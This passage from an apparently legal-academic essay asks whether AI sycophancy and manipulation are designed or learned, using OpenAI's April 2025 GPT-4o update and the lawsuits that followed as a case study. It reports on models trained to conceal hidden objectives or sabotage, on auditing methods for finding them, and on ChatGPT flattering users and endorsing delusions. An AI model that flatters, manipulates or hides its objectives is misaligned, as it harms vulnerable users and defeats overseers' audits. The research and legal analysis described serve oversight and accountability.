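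Even four rates may not be enough to determine the prompt's effect, because a prompt can affect training as well as the finished product. OpenAI applied its "Nerdy" reward only when the model had the "Nerdy" prompt, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. In the invented example, the 12% that remains after removing the prompt could come from preference training that used the same prompt. Measuring how much of it does would require retraining the model without the prompt.

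### Tracing a trait to training data or internal features

Some researchers look for the source of a trait inside the model. Yang and colleagues gave each model pairs of answers that differed only in whether they agreed with the user. They averaged the differences in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, to get a "direction" for sycophancy. Adding each model's direction to its activations raised SmolLM3's sycophancy score from 23.0 to 49.5 out of 100, but raised OLMo 3's only from 27.2 to 28.0.

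The researchers then measured how strongly each set of training data activated the direction. In all three models, the four highest-scoring datasets came from fine-tuning on sample conversations. That stage also used between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference training. These results are a good reason to examine those datasets first, but they do not prove that the datasets caused the sycophancy. The datasets contained many words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly measure cheerfulness.

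A stronger test is to remove the suspect examples and retrain. Blank and colleagues tried this with OLMo 3's preference data, using a method that had worked for another unwanted behaviour. Removing 60,000 pairs hardly reduced sycophancy. Training on about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs was enough to produce the full effect, so the cause seems to be spread thinly across the dataset. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) also reports only a slight reduction after removing 30,000 pairs. A company may therefore truthfully say that it searched its data and found nothing sycophantic, even though the data made its model sycophantic.

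### Audits for hidden objectives

Auditors looking for a hidden objective start without knowing what is wrong with the model. In a 2025 exercise, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when the high scores came from flaws in those models, and to hide this objective. They then asked four teams to find the problem. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, using those sources and well-chosen prompts. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages, failed.

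Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* later gave the same task to AI agents. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time and often failed because it settled on an early guess. Combining the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Searching the training data and inspecting the model's internals were again important.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to deny it. One behaviour was steering conversations so that the user became emotionally attached. An AI investigator with ordinary chat access identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best extra tool, which had another model write many opening passages for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools for inspecting the model's internals helped less. The investigator could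 make ten guesses and needed only one to be right, which is a more lenient standard than a court would apply.

Flattery and emotional bonding were among the easiest behaviours to find, because the models displayed them in ordinary conversation. Rarer behaviours are easier to miss. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, then uses a method that finds 58% of such behaviours and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, there is still about a 30% chance (0.21 ÷ 0.71) that the model has the behaviour.

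Two other studies had more success in narrower tests. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their behaviour. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, trained new models on the answers of models with hidden behaviours. When asked directly, the new models admitted to the behaviour in 65% of replies on average, compared with 22% for the originals. The 65% figure uses the checkpoint at which each new model admitted to it most often. The method worked much less well when the new model and the original had different base models.

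In all these exercises, the researchers had planted the behaviour and knew who wanted it. When investigators look into pleading, the behaviour has usually been documented already, and its origin is in dispute. An audit can reveal that a model pleads only with lonely users, for instance, but investigators still have to find out why it learned to do so.

### Counterfactual questions

When a driver causes a crash, lawyers ask what the driver would have done if things had been slightly different. Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023), in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, apply the same approach to computer programs. Their tool translates a program into logic and can prove what the program did (a factual question), whether it could have acted differently in at least one situation of a certain kind (a "might" question), and whether it would have acted that way in every such situation (a "would" question).

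Their main example is a self-driving car that enters a junction without right of way because another car is signalling a turn. The other car goes straight on and they collide. The self-driving car may have been careful, reckless or looking for a chance to crash, perhaps for insurance fraud. Two questions distinguish these explanations.

| Explanation | Might it have waited if the other car had signalled differently? | Would it have waited if it had arrived first and the other car had not been signalling? |
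|---|---|---|
| Careful | Yes | No |
| Reckless | No | No |
| Looking for a crash | No | Yes, to lure the other car in front of it |

An investigator can ask similar questions about a farewell. Might the app have let the user go if he had said he was late for work? Would it still have pleaded if he had already paid for the year? Judson and colleagues demonstrated their proofs on a simulated car and a decision tree, but larger programs can require a very large amount of computation. For a language model, it is more practical to rerun the conversation many times with one fact changed. A single example is enough to answer a "might" question with yes, but a "would" question is harder because no number of runs can rule out a rare exception.

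Judson and colleagues treat intention as a description of behaviour. If a program acts as a purposeful wrongdoer would, an investigator may describe it as one and then consider the responsibility of whoever controls it. This helps classify behaviour, but holding the controller responsible requires separate evidence, because the model may have learned the behaviour by itself, as with pleas timed to the end of a free trial.

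### Scoring functional intentionality

In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose measuring how far a system behaves like an intentional actor. Evaluators would score it from 0 to 4 on each of five traits: purpose (sticking to an objective), foresight (anticipating consequences), volition (acting without being told to), temporal commitment (persisting over time) and coherence (choosing steps that fit together). The average of these scores gives the system's level, and higher levels would call for closer human oversight. Chiappetta and Mahari describe the test as a proposal that nobody has yet validated.

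Suppose a companion app scores 3 on everything except foresight, where it scores 2. Its average of 2.8 puts it at level 2. If another evaluator gives it 3 for foresight, the average becomes 3.0 and the app moves to level 3. A one-point disagreement could therefore change how much oversight the app needs, and the proposal leaves the reliability of human scoring to later research.

The test would be a poor guide to whether a company designed its assistant to manipulate people, because an app that only sent a prewritten plea would score close to zero even though someone at the company wrote it. The score might still help show negligence if a company gave a system memory, planning and freedom to act but did little to supervise it.

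### What the model says about its goals

Asking a model why it pleads may produce a convincing but false answer. Prasanna and colleagues directly asked a model about hidden goals when it had none, and it often invented one, such as maximizing user engagement or promoting its fictional developer. Before any further training, 9% of its replies gave an invented goal that matched the description of the hidden behaviour, building emotional bonds. A lawyer could easily present such a reply as a confession of the company's business strategy.

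Reasoning that a model writes before it replies is somewhat better evidence of what training rewarded, but that reasoning may also come from a novel or from the character the model is playing. Explanations can also be too general to help. Judson and colleagues point out that the same explanation could be true of both their careful car and their crash-seeking car, namely that moving ahead would probably not cause a crash and would bring the car closer to its goal.

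### Causes and motives

Many of these experiments need materials that the company may no longer have. If it deleted the checkpoint from before preference training, nobody can directly measure the 3% in the invented example. The investigator could recreate the checkpoint from the original data, but retraining a large commercial model would usually cost far more than a single case could justify. A small copy is affordable, but the company can argue that the copy behaves differently from the product.

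Even complete access to a model and its training would not establish the company's motive. Suppose two companies train identical models on the share of users who return the next day. One hopes that better answers will bring people back. The other has read De Freitas and colleagues' study and expects the measure to produce guilt trips. It wants that result, and chose this measure because it looks harmless on paper. The two models would guilt-trip users equally often, and tests of the prompts, checkpoints and rewards would give the same results for both. To distinguish the two cases, an investigator would need evidence of what people at each company knew and wanted.

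## A worked case: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. This case has left more public evidence than any other case of unplanned manipulation by a chat assistant, and most of that evidence is in two accounts. OpenAI published the first on 2 May 2025, a week after the release. The second is a New York Times investigation from November 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs.

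OpenAI's account is strong evidence where the company admits a mistake, because it has little reason to invent one. The account is weaker on what staff knew before the release, where OpenAI has more to lose. The interviews cover this better, but nobody has published the internal messages described in them.

### From the March emails to the rollback

In late March 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update was known internally as GG. That month Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders received a stream of odd emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked a few lieutenants to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this put the new behaviour "on our radar".

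For the April 2025 update, OpenAI's engineers made many versions with slightly different training. They wanted to make better use of users' feedback, the memory feature and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

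The company picked the few versions that scored best on intelligence and safety and compared them in an A/B test. The winner became known as HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, return rates had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT.

The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH and said it felt off. It did too much to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI's managers had to weigh the update's good test results against what OpenAI calls the "subjective flags" of expert testers, and they decided to launch it.

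The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained at once. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Other replies were dangerous. In a case cited by Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT congratulated them on "speaking your truth". Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring GG, the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

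### Where the two accounts differ

| Question | OpenAI | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
|---|---|---|
| Did staff notice the sycophancy before launch? | Hands-on testing did not explicitly flag it, though some testers said the model felt slightly off | Model Behavior noticed excessive validation and opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, according to three employees |
| What did the A/B test find? | The users who tried the update seemed to like it | Users preferred HH and were more likely to return daily |
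| What caused the flattery? | Probably several changes in combination, including the thumbs-up signal | Training gave too much weight to exchanges that users liked |
| What did OpenAI restore? | An earlier version "with more balanced responses" | GG, which was also sycophantic |

Both accounts of the testing may be accurate. Staff could have discussed HH's flattery in a Slack channel without recording it in a test report, and OpenAI's wording covers only its hands-on testing. OpenAI also admits it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", so the dispute is about whether anyone had found the problem in HH itself before the launch.

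The answer affects how blameworthy the company was. If its staff knew only that models trained on approval tend to flatter, launching without a test for flattery was careless. If some of them had already found flattery in the version they were about to release, launching it begins to look reckless. It would then matter who was in the channel, because a warning that only a few designers read is much weaker evidence of the company's state of mind than one that reached the people who approved the launch.

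Accounts of the A/B test also differ on whether it showed users liking the answers or returning the next day. The difference matters because plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of pursuing engagement, which returning the next day reflects more directly than liking an answer, a form of approval. OpenAI says that its A/B tests generally look at usage patterns, but it does not give the return rate for this one.

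The system prompt may also have been a cause. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote on X that the prompt used at launch had "unintended behavior effects". If he was right, some of the flattery came from a written instruction. The Sunday-night prompt edit reduced the problem without retraining, which fits his explanation but does not confirm it, since a new prompt can also suppress behavior learned in training. Running HH and GG with both the old and new prompts would show how much the prompt contributed.

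### The flattery itself

No public evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI asked for a sycophantic model. The company's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, included the instruction "don't be sycophantic". A published rule is weak evidence of what a company wants. Withdrawing the HH update is stronger evidence because it was costly and embarrassing, but OpenAI did so after public ridicule. The rollback is good evidence that the company did not want flattery this obvious, but not that it objected to a milder kind.

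The best evidence for instructed behaviour is McLaughlin's remark about the system prompt, but he called the prompt's effects unintended. OpenAI's Model Behavior team had also spent years making ChatGPT sound warmer, but that is different from asking it to congratulate someone who has stopped taking medication.

The flattery is best graded as metric-driven. It would count as instructed if a prompt, a guideline for raters or an approved sample answer had called for praise regardless of merit. To check this, an investigator should ask for the full system prompt of 24 April, its edit history and the sample conversations used in fine-tuning.

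### The choice of reward signal

OpenAI chose the thumbs-up signal deliberately, so we need to grade how far it could have expected the result. Its reason was innocent, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The signal was one of several, and OpenAI did not expect it to undermine the others.

But the danger was well known by 2025. Academics had warned of it, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. They also describe a debate inside OpenAI in 2020 about Replika, which was then using the company's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, found that the model sometimes gave disturbing advice about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. She told the reporters that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable,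 it was foreseen".

Krueger was talking about companionship and return visits, and the people who added the thumbs-up signal five years later may never have heard of the debate. Her evidence makes it hard for OpenAI to say that nobody there had thought about such harm, but it does not prove that anyone predicted what this signal would do.

The public evidence supports a finding of metric-driven behaviour, and of negligence by OpenAI. A memo predicting that the thumbs-up signal would increase flattery would support a finding of recklessness. The most useful record may be a test result, because OpenAI says it often tests training changes separately before combining them. If it tested the thumbs-up signal on its own and the answers became more agreeable, the company had a warning in its own data. If the answers did not, OpenAI has a better case that the problem came from an unexpected effect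 of combining the changes.

### The decision to launch

OpenAI had good reason to be confident in HH. Its automated evaluations looked good, and users in the A/B test liked the update. Staff expected the change to be subtle, so they did not plan to announce it.

None of those evaluations measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI had discussed the risk and its own rules forbade the behaviour. The company was also researching emotional reliance but had not made that work part of the launch process. Its managers considered the testers' doubts and launched the update anyway, a decision OpenAI has since called "the wrong call".

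The launch's grade depends on what those managers had heard. If they knew only that HH felt slightly off, the flattery was still metric-driven when it reached the public, and launching HH was negligent at most. If they knew that Model Behavior had found HH sycophantic, the flattery was retained behaviour from the first day of the rollout. Three employees describe the channel and OpenAI's account does not contradict them, so some staff had probably identified the problem. Nobody has shown that the people who approved the launch had read the channel, so metric-driven is the safer grade for now.

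The channel's dated messages and member list, together with the record of the approval, would probably settle the matter. In Georgetown Law's July 2025 brief, former government technologists asked who had authorized the release and what score an update needed to pass. They also noted that ten days before the launch, OpenAI had removed "mass manipulation" from the risks it assesses before deployment. The removal proves little here, because the framework covering those risks deals with severe, large-scale harm, not everyday flattery.

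### Keeping GG in service

The case for retained behaviour is strongest for GG. After OpenAI withdrew HH, Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". The update before HH was GG, so he was apparently also criticizing the version that OpenAI had just restored. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August.

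Allan Brooks, a Toronto recruiter, spent much of May 2025 discussing a mathematical theory with ChatGPT, which told him that he had broken modern cryptography and should warn the authorities. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the logs and found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026). This suggests that the problem did not end with HH, although one very long conversation cannot show how GPT-4o behaved with most users.

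In OpenAI's defence, GG may well have been "more balanced" than HH, and no public test shows how sycophantic it was. Restoring the previous version is also a normal response to an emergency. The company kept working on the problem, and in June its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, presented plans to protect vulnerable users. These are good reasons for using GG for a few days or weeks, but they are less convincing for three months unless OpenAI tried to reduce GG's flattery in the meantime.

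Retained behaviour is therefore the right grade on the public evidence. OpenAI was already developing tests for sycophancy when it withdrew HH. Comparing GG's scores on those tests with its predecessor's would show whether the grade holds. If GG was no more sycophantic than its predecessor, restoring an older version would not have reduced sycophancy, though OpenAI would still have to explain what else it did. Notes from the meetings of 27 and 28 April should show whether anyone proposed restoring an older version and, if so, why the company rejected it.

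### GPT-5 and the October memo

GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o and more willing to challenge delusions. Common Sense Media and a team of Stanford psychiatrists compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at recognizing mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. A plaintiff who has to propose a safer design could cite GPT-5, but OpenAI could reply that the company did not yet have that model in April.

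After the August release, Heidecke's team checked a sample of conversations. It found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users and heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The figures do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's condition, but with numbers this large, OpenAI could no longer treat vulnerable users as a few strange cases.

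Some users found GPT-5 cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon made GPT-4o available again to paying subscribers, and in October Altman said that ChatGPT could safely become friendlier. That month Turley declared a "Code Orange". Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he wrote that the company was facing its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

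The memo is not evidence of what anyone intended in April, and a company can attract users without flattering them. OpenAI spokeswoman Hannah Wong said the company tracks whether people return because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful. But by October, OpenAI had learned from HH that a version that brings people back may also be sycophantic. If a later version became more flattering as teams pursued the 5%, OpenAI could not call that unforeseen. An investigator would need the A/B tests run for that goal and the sycophancy scores of the winning versions. OpenAI promised in May 2025 to let behavioural problems block a launch, so its records should also show whether it ever rejected a version that users returned to more often.

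### Raine and the coordinated proceeding

Plaintiffs in many of the lawsuits allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT sycophantic on purpose. The public evidence does not establish this, and no court has yet found it to be true.

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI replied in November that his death was "not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. This defence is about causation, so it would apply whether or not anyone had designed the flattery.

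Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released HH, so HH cannot have contributed to his death, though GG, which came out in late March, may have. His parents could still try to use the HH episode as evidence of how OpenAI treated warnings, but their case depends on the versions he used.

Seven more suits followed in November 2025. The petition to coordinate them, filed with San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster dependence through features such as memory, human-like mannerisms and "heightened sycophancy". On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve cases as proceeding No. 5431. OpenAI supported the petition, and Murphy included the Raine case over the family's opposition. He also paused the cases until a coordination judge took over, which delayed any ruling on whether the claims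 were legally sound.

Judge Ethan Schulman now presides over the proceeding, and MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that he approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 suits by 1 December. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, so product-liability law does not apply. Matthew Bergman, one of the families' lawyers, says that companies made "deliberate design decisions" to put emotional intimacy before safety.

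The parents of Zane Shamblin, who died at 23, have made one of the boldest claims about intent. They allege in a lawsuit that OpenAI deliberately aided or encouraged suicide by designing ChatGPT to stay engaged with suicidal users and validate their thinking (McGuireWoods, 2025). To prove intent, they would need evidence that this behaviour was instructed, and there is none in the public information about the April update.

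Other claims in the proceeding do not require proof that OpenAI meant to manipulate anyone. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for example, relies on strict liability, negligence and unfair competition.

GPT-4o changed several times, but the petition treats its first eight cases as involving the same product "and even version". The later cases cover a longer period. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5 became the default. Evidence about HH or GG may have little bearing on what ChatGPT told him. The lawyers will need to know which model and system prompt produced each conversation.

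### The state suits

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. In its complaint, the state calls sycophancy a "feature" that OpenAI designed "to manipulate users into deeper and deeper conversations". Four of the ten counts allege unfair, unconscionable or deceptive practices. The others are negligence, gross negligence, two forms of strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

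To support this, Florida cites ChatGPT's behavior and the money OpenAI makes from longer use. One of its examples is a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". An unplanned habit of agreeing could produce the same ratio, and so could users mostly asking questions whose answer is yes. The complaint quotes no prompt, guideline or memo in which OpenAI asked for flattery.

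Florida may not need proof of intent to manipulate. It seeks civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and under the state's consumer law a company acts wilfully if it "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Metric-driven flattery could meet that standard. The complaint is consistent with this reading, since it calls ChatGPT's friend-like design reckless "at very best" and wilful at worst.

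The gross negligence count relies partly on a different decision. Florida alleges that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time for safety tests before GPT-4o's original launch in May 2024, and that OpenAI completed the evaluation in a week. If true, this would be evidence of haste a year earlier, not of what Altman knew about HH. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit'* reports that OpenAI responded to the suit by describing new safeguards for minors, including age prediction and tools for parents. These measures may reduce future harm, but they do not answer the allegation about design.

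On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits against OpenAI. They mainly accuse it of making unfounded safety claims, but they also present its models' sycophancy and imitation of emotion as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. Bernard and Hendrix point out that the eight states share the same lawyers and that their complaints contain large identical passages, so the suits don't amount to eight independent investigations that reached the same conclusion.

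As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether GPT-4o's flattery was a defect or whether OpenAI intended it. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published on 1 December, describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit* describes a federal ruling from April 2026, but that ruling concerned only the overlap with a state suit.

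### The same facts under three legal tests

An effects test doesn't require settling the dispute about the Slack channel. OpenAI's A/B test is useful evidence because it compared similar groups of users and reportedly found that more of them returned with HH. But returning to a product is not an injury, so a regulator would also have to show that the flattery misled people or impaired their choices. Brooks's case is a promising example. Florida alleges that ChatGPT told him he needed a paid subscription to work out his theory fully, and that he bought one immediately. If false praise led him to pay, the practice could be deceptive even if everyone at OpenAI wanted an honest model.

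Negligence fits the public evidence best. OpenAI admits that it had discussed sycophancy, had no launch test for it and released HH despite its testers' doubts. Anthropic's test had existed since 2022, so checking was possible. OpenAI could argue that it tested more thoroughly than many companies and that existing tests might have missed HH's style of flattery. Williams and colleagues found that public tests often missed harmful behaviour, which supports that argument but does not explain why OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process.

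Causation is harder to prove. HH was in use for only about five days, so an injured user would have to connect the harm to those days or sue over GG or another version. In California, plaintiffs generally cannot use later repairs to prove negligence, so the rollback could be inadmissible for that purpose, though this rule does not apply to strict liability claims.

The launch of HH is a poor basis for punitive damages, which require strong proof of serious wrongdoing at a senior level. The managers had favourable test results, and the company reversed the decision within days. Messages showing that a senior executive knew before launch that HH was endorsing delusions would strengthen the case for punitive damages, but the employees describe excessive praise, not a known danger to life.

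A better argument can be made from GG. Altman is an officer of OpenAI, he had seen the emails in March, and he apparently knew that GG was sycophantic. In its account of 2 May, OpenAI wrote that behaviour like HH's could raise concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. By that day at the latest, the company understood the danger of sycophancy, and hundreds of millions of people were still using GG.

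OpenAI would reply that "annoying" does not mean "dangerous", that GG was milder than HH, and that a company building safeguards is not consciously disregarding anyone's safety. Given the high standard of proof, that reply would probably succeed on the public evidence. It would be much weaker if company records showed that executives knew that GG was harming users, could have switched to a safer version, and kept GG for its math and coding scores.

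## Should the distinction affect liability?

Under an effects test, a court could rule on GPT-4o's flattery without establishing why the model flattered users, while a claim for punitive damages would depend largely on what executives knew. Scholars disagree about how much intention should matter. Some would ignore it, some would make fault or intention a condition of liability, and some would consider intention only when setting the penalty. Others argue that a model's behaviour is never wholly unintended, because people choose what it learns from and what training rewards.

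### Ignoring intention

A user who stops taking medication because an assistant praised the idea suffers the same harm whether an employee wrote the praise or training produced it. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) write that today's AI programs have no intentions in the human sense. If liability required intention, a company might escape it by replacing an employee with a program, and Ayres and Balkin argue that this substitution should not lower anyone's duty of care.

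Ayres and Balkin propose two ways to avoid this. Courts could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, or they could compare the company's conduct with what a reasonable company would have done. In defamation cases, for example, designers would have to choose training data carefully, filter harmful output, test thoroughly and keep updating the system. Ayres and Balkin would not require proof of intention, but they would usually still require fault. Strict liability would apply only where it already applies to people.

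One argument is that the law considers a human speaker's state of mind mainly to protect freedom. A public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, because a stricter rule would frighten people out of useful criticism. This reason does not apply to a language model, because it cannot be frightened.

Liability could still deter the company that runs the assistant, which might respond by making it refuse to discuss medication or grief at all. Ayres and Balkin reply that listeners' rights generally get the same protection as speakers' rights, not more. This is only a partial answer, because newspaper readers benefit when the law tolerates journalists' honest mistakes, and chatbot users would get less of that benefit under this proposal. A reviewer at Jotwell, a site where academics discuss legal scholarship,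 doubts that product-liability claims over AI defamation will survive recent Supreme Court decisions that emphasize the speaker's state of mind.

Presuming that a chatbot intends whatever is foreseeable would also blur the line between a company that wanted its chatbot to guilt-trip users and one that merely should have expected it to. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, recounts that a 1961 English ruling treated the natural consequences of an act as intended, whether or not the defendant had foreseen them. Lawyers soon abandoned this test because it similarly blurred the line between murder and manslaughter. A standard of reasonable conduct avoids this problem.

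In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) are more willing to speak of intention. They propose using a list of factors to decide when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the system a legal person.

### Requiring fault or intention

One argument for requiring fault is fairness. Under the theory of corrective justice, tort law makes wrongdoers repair their wrongs. Huberman points out that when a machine learns for itself, its harmful effects may not be traceable to a wrongful act by any designer, manufacturer or user. If so, a company that has to pay can fairly complain that it did nothing wrong. Shrestha, in *Nature, Nurture, or Neither*, similarly separates harms caused by human design, such as flaws in code, from harms that come from an AI system's own judgement, which people influenced but did not design.

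Another argument concerns free speech. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) relies on *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Supreme Court overturned a bookseller's conviction for possessing an obscene book. A bookseller liable for every book in the shop would stock fewer of them, and the public would lose access to lawful ones. Barthold fears that a Michigan bill would have a similar effect on chatbots. Under the bill, chatbots used by minors must not be "foreseeably capable" of various harms, including prioritizing validation of a user's beliefs. Barthold doubts that a state may forbid a model to agree too much with a teenager's opinions. FIRE, a free-speech organization, argues that successful lawsuits would make companies treat every adult as if on suicide watch.

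The third argument is that liability without intent could discourage innovation. Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, argues that strict liability works when a maker can predict injuries, and so prevent them or insure against them. He argues that makers of opaque AI systems often can't predict them, and that only large companies could afford the risk. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, makes a related argument that liability for negligent design could keep small rivals out of the market. It adds that the same is true of all such liability and that driverless cars aren't exempt, so the argument might justify an exception for damaged reputations but not for physical injuries. Texas adopted an intent standard partly to be friendlier to innovation, according to DLA Piper's *Texas adopts the Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025).

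The arguments from fairness and innovation support requiring fault. Negligence is a form of fault, so these arguments don't show that a careless company should escape liability just because it meant no harm.

Barthold's argument does not support a rule based on intention either. Barthold counts a company's choices of training data, objectives and safeguards as editorial decisions that the First Amendment protects. A company that deliberately trained an assistant to be agreeable would then have at least as strong a claim to protection as one that did so by accident. Barthold would allow some narrow laws, such as a ban on deceptively telling people that they needn't see a doctor. The comparison with a bookseller is also imperfect, because Smith had not written the books, whereas a company can test and retrain the model that writes its assistant's replies.

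The best objection to requiring intention is that plaintiffs could almost never prove it. Bathaee argues that when even a system's builders cannot foresee its decisions, a court can infer little about what they intended. Bathaee would therefore make the legal test depend on how closely people supervise the system and how well they understand it.

| | People can see how it decides | People cannot see how it decides |
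|---|---|---|
| **More supervision** | Ordinary tests of intent and causation | Relying on it blindly can be evidence of intent |
| **Less supervision** | Liability for negligent training, testing or monitoring | Broad liability, because the company bears the risk of using a system it does not understand |

In Bathaee's scheme, a chat assistant is both inscrutable and unsupervised, since nobody reads each reply before the user does. Bathaee would therefore ask whether it was reasonable to deploy the system at all, and would apply something close to strict liability only for dangerous uses, which might include a companion app for lonely people. But the case for treating assistants as inscrutable has weakened since 2018. Investigators can now compare checkpoints, rerun conversations and test reward models, so a company has less excuse for not knowing what its training produced.

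### What each rule rewards

A rule based on a company's state of mind can also discourage the company from looking for problems. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech* (2023) warns that if liability requires recklessness or worse, developers may avoid finding out what their models output or why.

This example uses invented numbers to show how strong the temptation can be. A new model has a 30% chance of having a harmful trait, such as encouraging delusions, and the trait would cause harm of 100. A test that always finds the trait costs 5, and a fix costs 20.

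Suppose the company has to pay only for harm from a trait that it knew about and kept. It then pays nothing if it doesn't test. Testing costs 5, and three times in ten the company also has to pay 20 for the fix, for an average of 5 + 0.3 × 20 = 11. Skipping the test therefore saves the company an average of 11 and costs its users an average of 30.

If the company pays for the assistant's effects, skipping the test costs it 0.3 × 100 = 30, while testing still costs 11, so it tests. A negligence rule gives the same incentive as long as courts consider it unreasonable to skip a precaution that costs 11 and prevents harm of 30.

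An effects rule and a negligence rule give different results when prevention costs more than the expected harm. Suppose a small app's trait has a 30% chance of causing harm of 10. The expected harm is 3, so a test costing 5 is not worth running. If the harm occurs, the company must compensate the people it hurt under an effects rule, but not under a negligence rule.

Even an effects rule can fail to make testing worthwhile for the company, because many injured users never sue or cannot prove causation. If users recover only a third of their losses, a company that skips the test pays 10 in damages, which is again less than the test costs.

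### When a company's own research becomes evidence

Testing also produces records that plaintiffs can use. In a press release announcing the state's lawsuit, the Florida Attorney General accuses OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings. Hilbert uses OpenAI's own estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania to argue that the company is responsible for how it serves them. A cautious lawyer might conclude that it is safer not to run such studies.

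Suppose the fix in the example fails one time in five. Users recover half their losses if the company has no test records, but all their losses if it has records of finding the trait. Skipping the test costs the company 15, half the expected harm of 30. Testing costs 17, which is 11 plus an average of 0.3 × 0.2 × 100 = 6 in compensation for failed fixes. The company saves 2 by not testing, although testing would reduce the expected harm from 30 to 6.

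The table shows how two proposed solutions would change that choice. A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it takes specified precautions. An adverse inference lets a court assume that a test the company didn't run would have found the trait. Here, that inference is strong enough for users to recover everything.

| Rule | Cost of skipping the test | Cost of testing | Cheaper choice | Average loss left with users |
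|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 15 | 17 | Skip the test | 15 |
| Safe harbour for testing and attempting a fix | 15 | 11 | Test | 6 |
| Adverse inference if there was no test | 30 | 17 | Test | 0 |

A direct duty to test would also work. In this example, any fine above 2 for skipping the test, if certain to be imposed, would be enough, even if no injured user ever sued.

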